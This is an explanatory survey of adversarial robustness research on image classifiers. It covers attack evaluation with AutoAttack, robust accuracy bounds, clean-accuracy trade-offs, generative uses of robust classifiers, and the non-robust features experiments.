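*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They replaced any step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and averaged the gradient over many runs when a defence acted at random. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients.

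### AutoAttack

Designing a separate attack to test each defence takes expertise and makes results hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

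- The first is PGD with the self-adjusting step size, raising the cross-entropy loss for the true class.
- The second is a targeted version of the same search, run separately against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, and also takes one target at a time.
- The fourth, called Square, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others.

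The targeted search raises

(Z(x)ₜ − Z(x)ᵧ) / (Z₁ − ½(Z₃ + Z₄))

where y is the true class, t is the target, and Z₁, Z₃ and Z₄ are the largest, third largest and fourth largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, but it leaves this ratio unchanged.

Choosing a target class helps an attack succeed even when any wrong class would count. An untargeted search tends to move toward whichever wrong class is easiest to approach from the starting point, and it can get stuck on the way. Separate targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes, try other routes.

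### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of images that no change within the budget can make the model misclassify. Nobody can try every change, and an attack may miss one that works, so any figure found by attack is an upper bound on the true one, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out. Stronger attacks lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network from 95.6% under one sign step to 93.2% under 40 PGD steps, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. In Reznik and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, AutoAttack gave figures 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower than 100-step PGD did.

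Mathematical verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no allowed change can succeed. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, also gives guarantees, but they hold only with high probability. The leading models have no comparable lower bound.

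AutoAttack can itself be too weak. RobustBench does not accept some kinds of model that AutoAttack tests poorly, including classifiers with zero input gradients and classifiers that act at random. It also invites tailored attacks and publishes the lowest accuracy found by any attack alongside AutoAttack's figure. Those corrections matter most for defences that add a component to an already robust model, as these four entries do.

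| Addition and base model | Base model, lowest known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

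MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their averages. Attackers defeated it by substituting a smoother operation when computing gradients, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had done with other defences. For the neural ODE block, they also used adversarial images made for the base model. In all four cases, robustness rose under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack the modified model was less robust than its base model. People still cite the 75.28% in the first row as the CIFAR-10 record, but the unmodified base model now ranks first.

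The top ImageNet result on RobustBench may need a similar correction, because that model also uses MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the model's robust accuracy as 62.12%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without a standard model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. One ranking covers CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The table gives average clean accuracy and the average gap to standard models, in percentage points.

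| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

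The gap to the best standard model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness. On ImageNet, that model is CoCa, which reached 91.0% accuracy after Google trained it on billions of additional images. Comparing each robust model with a standard model of the same architecture is fairer. Bunzel found matches for 184 models, but only 90 were exact, and the other 94 used a related network. The last column uses only the exact matches. The difference is largest on CIFAR-100, where only ten models had an exact match.

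Even an exact match depends on how well the standard network was trained. Bunzel takes 96.0% as the standard accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while the copy on RobustBench scores 94.78%. The averages also include old and unsuccessful defences. Four of the CIFAR-10 models keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, so their clean accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses by being made robust.

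The best recent robust models lose less clean accuracy. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy 2.6 or 3.8 percentage points below its standard counterpart's, depending on which of the two figures for the standard model is used. But its training data included 20 million synthetic images, while that of RobustBench's standard model included none, so the gap could be larger with equal data. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

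Wang and colleagues' comparison of one and three attack steps is more controlled because the architecture and data stayed the same. Using three steps instead of one in the final phase raised robust accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0, from 75.0% to 73.0%. Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable, and this has been proved for one artificial task.

Combining two networks can also limit the loss of clean accuracy. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 systems that mix the outputs of a robust network with those of a more accurate ResNet-152. Both have a clean accuracy of about 95.2%, slightly above that of the standard WideResNet-28-10, and their robust accuracies are 68.06% and 69.71%.

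## Attacking a robust classifier with a larger budget

Adversarial training protects a classifier only against changes about as large as those used in training. An attacker who makes changes many times larger can usually alter a robust model's label too. Two experiments from overlapping teams at MIT showed that an image altered this much often looks like the new class. The 2018 attack pushed each image away from its true class and could end in any other class, while the 2019 attack pushed each image toward a class the researchers chose.

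### Pushing images away from their true class

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared a standard network with two robust ones, one trained against ℓ2 changes and the other against ℓ∞ changes. Starting from ordinary test images, they ran untargeted PGD to maximize the loss for the true class within the budget. They used the same budget for all three networks, and it was generally far larger than the one used to train the robust networks.

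Their photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that merges similar classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, cat, bird and fish. The table gives the ℓ2 budgets. The figures in brackets are the root-mean-square change per number in the image, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Dataset | Training budget | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 (14) | 4 (36) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 (1.4) | 4.7 (22) |
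| Restricted ImageNet | 1 (0.7) | 40 (26) |

The robust network was trained to withstand an average change of less than one brightness level on photographs, and the attack could change them by an average of 26. The ℓ∞ budget for the same photographs was 0.005 (about 1.3 levels) in training and 0.25 (about 64 levels) in the attack. Changes this large can replace the object in a picture, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their goldfinch. Tsipras and colleagues accept that nobody could train a network to keep its label under such an attack, because the true class can change.

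On the standard network, the attack produced noisy versions of the original photographs. The noise is easy to see at 26 levels, so at this budget the perturbations for the two kinds of model differ in shape rather than visibility. A standard ImageNet classifier's label usually changes at a much smaller budget, and the rest of the allowed change only adds more noise.

On the robust networks, the same budget produced recognisable features of another class, and the resulting image could often pass for a member of that class. Tsipras and colleagues judged this by looking at sample images from all three datasets.

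The attack here is untargeted, but untargeted attacks tend to end up pushing an image toward a single class. Once the classifier gives "cat" most of the probability for a picture of a dog, the attack mainly raises the "cat" logit and lowers the "dog" logit. This probably explains why an image takes on the features of one other class rather than a mixture of several.

Tsipras and colleagues count these pictures as further evidence that adversarial training does not work by masking gradients. If the gradients of these robust networks were misleading, following them should not produce plausible images of another class.

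They then blended each original image x with its attacked version x + δ, showing x + αδ as α rose from 0 to 1. The intermediate images looked like plausible stages between the two classes. Blending two unrelated photographs gives a double exposure, but each attacked image was made from its original, so their outlines probably still lined up.

Until then, such smooth transitions had mostly required generative models, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that adversarial training gives similar results because, like GAN training, it minimises over one set of variables while maximising over another.

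The effect had appeared before on simpler images. Tsipras and colleagues credit Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised large input gradients during training and found that digits and letters altered by targeted attacks then resembled the target class.

### Pushing images toward a chosen class

Santurkar and colleagues instead ran targeted PGD, lowering the loss for a chosen class t. Unlike the untargeted attack, this tests whether the attacker controls which features appear. For their main demonstration, they trained a network on Restricted ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3.5, then attacked it with 500 steps of length 1 and a budget of 300. The same photograph took on features of whichever class they targeted.

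A budget of 300 hardly limits the attack. Every image of this size is within a distance of ½√150,528, or about 194, of a uniform mid-grey one, so the attack could replace most photographs almost entirely. The result therefore depended on the starting image, the number of steps and the network's gradient, and hardly at all on the norm limit.

### Generating pictures from random seeds

If the gradient can turn a dog into a cat, it may also be able to make a cat from nothing in particular. Gradient descent from a fixed starting point always gives the same picture, so variety has to come from the starting points. For each class y, Santurkar and colleagues computed the mean μᵧ and covariance Σᵧ of its training images and drew random seeds from the normal distribution with those values:

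x₀ ~ N(μᵧ, Σᵧ)

Such a seed reflects which colours tend to occur where in the class, and how they vary together, but it contains no definite object. To keep the covariance manageable, they shrank the 224 × 224 images fourfold in each direction before computing it, then enlarged the seeds. From each seed they ran targeted PGD toward class y. On ImageNet they used an ε of 40 and 60 steps of length 1. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50 that they had trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 3. They added no second network and no rule about what natural images look like.

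To judge the pictures, they used two standard scores, both of which depend on Inception, the ImageNet classifier. The Inception Score uses the probabilities p(y|x) that Inception assigns to each generated image x, and their average p(y) over all the images:

IS = exp( average over x of Σᵧ p(y|x) log[ p(y|x) / p(y) ] )

The score is high when Inception labels each image confidently and the labels cover many classes evenly. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 1, when every image gets the same output, to 1,000, when every label is certain and all classes are equally common.

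The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the generated images with real ones. As *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) describes, a pretrained encoder turns both sets of images into feature vectors. If the real vectors have mean μ and covariance C, and the generated ones have mean μ′ and covariance C′, the usual formula is

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + trace( C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½ )

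A lower FID is better, and the score is zero when the means and covariances match. The table compares the robust classifier with BigGAN, the leading GAN at the time.

| Measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Real training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception Score (higher is better) | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| ImageNet, FID (lower is better) | 36.0 | 7.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Inception Score (higher is better) | 7.5 | 9.22 | 11.2 |

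On ImageNet, the robust classifier gets a better Inception Score than BigGAN but a much worse FID. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to how each method makes its images. Their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer from one model to another, so an image that maximises the robust classifier's score for "cat" is likely to make Inception confidently predict "cat" too. Confident predictions raise the Inception Score. A GAN is instead trained to make images that are indistinguishable from real ones, which is closer to what FID measures.

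The Inception Score also doesn't use real images. A program that repeatedly produced the same convincing picture for each class could score close to 1,000. Its FID would be poor, because the covariance of its features would be far too small. The score of 259.0 is therefore good evidence that the pictures contain strong class features, but only weak evidence that they look more real than BigGAN's. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since BigGAN's images were 256 × 256. At 128 × 128, BigGAN's Inception Score falls to 166.5.

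The classifier used to generate these pictures was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, but generation can still work at that accuracy. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right only 0.1% of the time, and a classifier can confuse similar breeds of dog but still have a good direction for making an image more like a dog. The target class is also chosen in advance, so the classifier doesn't have to identify it from the image.

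A later paper, *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, attributes this ability to how adversarial training shapes an energy function around real images. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build on the ability in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, using adversarial training to produce both a robust classifier and an image generator in a single framework.

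### Horses, zebras and blue sky

The same attack can edit photographs. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, then altered photographs of horses to raise the "zebra" score, which gave the horses stripes. Attacks on other classifiers turned apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones. Training required only a set of pictures for each class, not matched pairs such as the same animal with and without stripes. The budget was 60, but the attack took 80 steps of length 0.5, so the number of steps limited the change to 40.

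The successful horse and zebra classifier was trained against ℓ2 changes. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one against ℓ∞ changes on the same photographs, raising its score for "horse" did not turn zebras into plausible horses. The network appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. With only two classes, the background can be enough to separate most of the pictures, and training against small changes does not discourage a classifier from relying on it, because a small change cannot remove a sky. A large-budget attack brings out whatever features the robust model uses, which may not belong to the object named by the label.

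Santurkar and colleagues suggest training on richer data, where backgrounds are less informative. They also translated horses to zebras and apples to oranges with a single robust classifier trained on all of ImageNet.

With an added penalty, the method can repair part of a picture. They replaced a square patch with the image's average colour and minimised

L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

where m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The penalty discourages changes outside the patch, so the class features appear mainly inside it. Many of the repairs resembled the originals. Some were plausible but different, and others were clearly wrong.

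Sharpening small photographs worked less well than the samples suggest. On Restricted ImageNet pictures reduced eightfold, the method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images. The typical error was therefore about 21.4 brightness levels instead of 22.0. The results looked much sharper, especially around the object, but most of the added detail evidently did not match the original photograph.

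### Guiding a diffusion model

By 2022, diffusion models had overtaken GANs. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. To steer it toward a class y, Dhariwal and Nichol had proposed in 2021 to add a classifier's gradient at every step. The idea follows from Bayes' rule. If xₜ is the partly denoised image at step t, then log p(xₜ|y) = log p(xₜ) + log p(y|xₜ) − log p(y). The last term does not depend on the image, so

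∇ log p(xₜ|y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a classifier trained on noisy images supplies the second, ∇ log p(y|xₜ). This second term is also the direction of a targeted attack with target class y, so guidance from a standard classifier may push the picture toward patterns that raise the classifier's score for y without adding anything a person would recognise.

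Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, guided diffusion with a robust classifier instead of a standard one. Adversarial training constrains the classifier's gradient, which ordinary training doesn't do directly, because the attack uses the gradient and the loss depends on the attacked image. They trained the classifier on 128 × 128 ImageNet images. They added the noise for a random diffusion step to each image, then attacked the noisy image with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, stopping as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Otherwise, the combination of heavy noise and a full attack could overwhelm the network early in training.

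They also compared the two classifiers under a large-budget targeted attack, with seven steps and an ℓ2 budget of 100, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 115 brightness levels at this image size. Attacking the robust classifier produced pictures that were less noisy and looked more like the target class. The comparison probably understates the difference from an ordinary model, because the standard classifier had already trained on random noise, which makes gradients somewhat easier to interpret.

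The main test used 50,000 images generated by a diffusion model that also received the class label. Besides FID, the table gives precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones.

| Measure | No classifier | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
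|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from having a classifier, and robustness adds only 0.12. The robust classifier makes pictures more realistic but less varied. Part of this difference may come from the strength of the guidance, since stronger guidance trades variety for realism. Kawar and colleagues multiplied the robust gradient by 1 and the standard one by 0.5, choosing the setting that worked best for each.

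FID may not be a reliable measure here either. Kawar and colleagues cite the concern that gradients from a standard classifier could act as an attack on Inception, improving the score without improving the images. They therefore showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same noise and class label, and asked which image was more realistic and closer to the description. People had a clear but modest preference for the robust classifier, which was favoured in 40.4% of 5,018 answers, compared with 32.4% for the standard one. The remaining answers rated the pair equal.

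Classifiers can also give usable guidance without adversarial training. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) uses "robust" to mean trained on the noise of the diffusion process. It reports that non-robust classifiers lose much of their accuracy on noisy images and give unstable gradients, and it proposes a way to stabilise the gradients.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses robust gradients for a different purpose, to correct images generated by a flow matching model. Such a model turns random noise into an image along a learned path, and slight errors in the path cause slight errors in the image. Running the model backward from real images gives intermediate points that lead to real images when the model runs forward. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these points from the ones the model normally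 passes through, rather than to distinguish kinds of object, and used its gradient to nudge new images toward the better path.

On CIFAR-10, one such correction lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.57. When Bojan and colleagues left out adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and further corrections did not help consistently. A network trained to directly estimate the direction of the correct path did better than the robust classifier, reaching 3.45 with one correction, and it depended less on which flow model it was correcting.

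### Images that show what would have to change

A large-budget attack on a robust model also serves as an explanation. If the network labels a photograph "cat", the attacked version shows what the picture would need for the label to be "dog". Researchers call this a counterfactual image. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to find counterfactuals by minimising

r(x, x′) + λL(x′, t)

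where r is a distance between the original and the altered input. This is the penalised search of Szegedy and colleagues with the distance left open. On a standard image classifier with a pixel distance, the solution is an adversarial example, which explains little to a person.

One remedy is to explain only robust classifiers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, instead explain a standard classifier and measure distance with a robust network. They search among the outputs of StyleGAN, a generator g that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic image. This excludes most shapeless noise, but a powerful generator can still produce a realistic cat that the classifier labels "dog". The robust network is meant to rule out such images.

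Their method finds a whole path of images, from the original to the counterfactual. The path has T + 1 latent codes, z₀ to z_T, and its energy is

E = (T/2) Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

Here hₖ is the output of layer k of a robust ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The weight wₖ is one over the number of values in that layer, which keeps large layers from dominating. Because the formula squares each step, one big jump adds more energy than several small ones covering the same distance. A low-energy path is therefore short and has even steps, with distances measured in the robust network's layer outputs. The shortest such path is a geodesic.

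1. **Endpoints.** Encode the original photograph as z₀ and any photograph of the target class as z_T. Fill in the codes between them along a straight line.
2. **Path.** Hold both ends fixed and take 200 gradient steps to lower E.
3. **Release.** Let z_T move, and take 300 steps to lower E + λL(g(z_T), t), where L is the loss of the standard classifier. Start λ at 0.0001 and multiply it by 5 every 50 steps.
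4. **Shortening.** At the same intervals, find the point on the path closest to the original that the classifier already labels as the target. Make it the new endpoint, and insert midpoints to restore the number of codes.

This search starts from a real member of the target class and moves toward the original image while keeping the target label, whereas an ordinary attack starts at the original and looks nearby for a point where the label changes. When λ grew on a schedule, 95% of the endpoints still had the target label. With λ fixed at 0.0001, only 37% did, because the energy term pulled the rest back to the original class.

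The table compares the method with earlier searches over StyleGAN codes, on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Robust FID is FID computed with features from a robust network, so it is harder to improve with changes that affect only a standard network.

| Search method | FID | Robust FID | Pixel ℓ2 distance | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 23.5 | 46.7 | 1.49 | 92% |
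| Loss plus pixel distance | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.73 | 98% |
| Steps adjusted using pixel distance | 12.9 | 37.8 | 1.32 | 96% |
| Steps adjusted using standard features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 1.45 | 94% |
| Robust geodesic | 8.3 | 9.1 | 1.14 | 95% |

The search that penalises pixel distance changes the label most often and stays closest to the original in pixels, but it has the worst robust FID, and Zaher and colleagues describe its pictures as adversarial examples. The robust geodesic changes the label less often and ends up further from the original in pixels, but it gives much more realistic members of the target class. The choice of starting photograph makes little difference. When cats were turned into dogs, the results from 15 different target photographs differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random pairs of dogs do.

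Zaher and colleagues also isolated the effect of robustness by running the simplest search, which lowers only the classification loss, on both a standard classifier and a robust one. The robust classifier lowered FID from 25.4 to 13.2 and robust FID from 39.7 to 16.6. The geodesic method reached an FID of 8.5 and a robust FID of 9.4 on a standard classifier. The robust classifier's gradients therefore improved even a search confined to realistic images, though some of the resulting images still had irregular fur or changed more of the animal than necessary.

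Some of the geodesic method's advantage comes from the metric used to score it. The method minimises distance in one robust network's features, so it should do well on scores computed from a different robust network's features, even though Zaher and colleagues kept the two networks separate. Its lead on ordinary FID is smaller but still clear. They collected no human ratings. They warn that a robust network resists only small changes to images like those it trained on, so its distances become less reliable along a path that moves far from those images.

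Such a picture may not explain the standard classifier at all. An invisible perturbation would also have changed that classifier's label, but the method deliberately excludes such perturbations. It instead produces a visible change that is sufficient to alter the label and is partly shaped by the generator and the robust network. Zaher and colleagues do have some evidence that this change engages the classifier's own features. They divided the rise in the target's logit by the change in the classifier's last hidden layer, and the ratio was 0.43 for their method and 0.25 for the next best. This shows that the change moves the classifier efficiently toward the target, but a classifier that normally relies on faint texture could still respond strongly to a new pair of ears.

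## Training on mislabelled adversarial images to see what attacks exploit

An attack on a standard classifier usually adds static that looks meaningless to people. The static may exploit accidental flaws in one network's weights, or it may contain faint patterns that people overlook but that also occur in real photographs of the target class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested the second possibility by training new networks on attacked images labelled with the attacker's target class. If the static only exploits one network's flaws, a new network should learn nothing from it about real photographs.

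### Relabelling the attacked images

The experiment has five steps.

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on ordinary images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. Either draw it at random, or always use the next class on the list, so that on CIFAR-10 every deer gets the target "dog" and every dog gets "frog".
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD against the standard network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3 on Restricted ImageNet. Both allow a root-mean-square change of about two brightness levels.
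4. Replace each image's label with its target.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, then test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every label in the fixed-target set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network trained on it classified 43.7% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. It also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of test images, so the result does not depend on one test set.

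Ilyas and colleagues explain this with non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)

is also positive, so that it still points to the right class after the worst allowed change. A non-robust feature is useful on real images, but a small change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not a person would notice it.

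### Why fixed targets are the harder test

When targets are chosen at random, the pictures labelled "dog" show every kind of object, so their visible content gives no clue to the label before the attack, but the attack can add a slight one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to comments on the paper. A feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. That shift is too small to disguise a dog as a cat, so the feature is robust. With random labels, the feature averages 0 under both labels before the attack. Afterwards it averages 0.1 among images labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog", and a network can learn from the difference.

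In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect and found that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy in the random-target experiment, which is above chance but far below the full 88%.

Fixed targets remove this loophole. Every picture labelled "dog" now shows a deer, and a shift of 0.1 is too small to change that. A network that learned the visible content would label real deer "dog" and real dogs "frog", and would get almost every test image wrong. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied on patterns that the attack reversed, even though the visible content also predicted the training labels. When Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the test images the same way as the training images, the network's accuracy was only 16.2%, which shows that it had learned more from the static than from the objects.

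### Attacking a robust model instead

For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues made the same kinds of CIFAR-10 training sets by attacking a robust model they had trained with the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They still trained the new networks in the ordinary way.

| Model attacked to make the images | Random targets, true test labels | Fixed targets, true test labels | Fixed targets, shifted test labels |
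|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

An attack this small rarely changes a robust model's prediction, so it adds few non-robust features of the target class. In the fixed-target set, the new network mostly learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels. The 25.2% for random targets probably includes a good deal of the leakage Goh describes, because an attack on a robust model has to shift features that model uses.

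### Rebuilding the images from a robust model's features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, then removing them from the training images should make a network more robust without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them by rebuilding each image x from the features a robust model uses. They began with an unrelated training image and changed it by gradient descent to minimise

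‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂

where g gives the outputs of the robust model's last hidden layer and xᵣ is the rebuilt image. The rebuilt image keeps the label of x. Anything left over from the starting image is useless for predicting that label, because they chose the starting image at random. They also built a second set from a standard model's features, then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way.

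| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, rebuilt from a standard model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, rebuilt from a robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. But this change didn't provide most of the benefit of adversarial training. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At the smaller budget, the network's robust accuracy was about 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on ordinary ones.

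In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and measured a robust accuracy of 42.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at the usual 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* had taken such a gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues think the network had instead learned non-robust features again. To check, they rebuilt the images again, this time from the newly trained network's features. The results resembled the starting images rather than the labelled class, as they do for a standard model. A training set can therefore contain robust features without forcing an ordinary network to use them in a robust way.

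### Ten thousand weak features

A small artificial problem shows how features too weak to notice can make a classifier both accurate and fragile. Tsipras and colleagues consider two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

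With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the class only about 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. This mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class. Each shift is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but the mean of the features' average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is right 95% of the time. Because it is always +1 or −1, no shift smaller than 1 can change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has a standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

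Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces a trade-off on this problem. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ here is an error rate, then its robust accuracy is at most

p/(1 − p) × δ

against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% the bound is also 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves.

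To derive the bound, let a be the classifier's error rate when the strong feature is right, and b its error rate when the strong feature is wrong. Its overall error is pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ. A shift of 2η makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so an attacked example whose strong feature is right looks just like an unattacked example from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier mislabels that unattacked example with probability b, so it labels the attacked one correctly with probability b. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability a on attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pb + (1 − p)a. Since p is at least ½, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the overall error.

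More training data would not help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier, including the most accurate one. But the theorem requires that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the weak features correct it in a way a small attack can reverse. If p is 1, the strong feature gives both perfect accuracy and perfect robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds a fragile one. Robust image classifiers lose some clean accuracy, but that alone doesn't show that natural images have the structure the theorem assumes.

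Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this behavior in linear classifiers for MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength. Training a standard classifier on only the strongly related pixels also made it more robust. As they added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

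### Why attacks transfer

Adversarial images made for one network often fool another, even when they have different architectures and training images. In the artificial problem, any accurate classifier has to combine the same weak features in roughly the same way, so a shift that fools one will fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks trained on similar photographs likewise learn many of the same non-robust features.

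To test this, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that scored higher on real test images after this training were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by adversarial images from the ResNet-50. The same pattern held when they counted only attacks that reached the chosen target. Five architectures are too few to be conclusive, but this is the result we would expect if different architectures learn the same features.

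Making a second network return one chosen class can be much harder than just making it misclassify the image. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) used PGD to alter ImageNet pictures so that a VGG19 network would assign them chosen classes. The attack reached the target 95.7% of the time on that network but only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time on four others, not much better than guessing.

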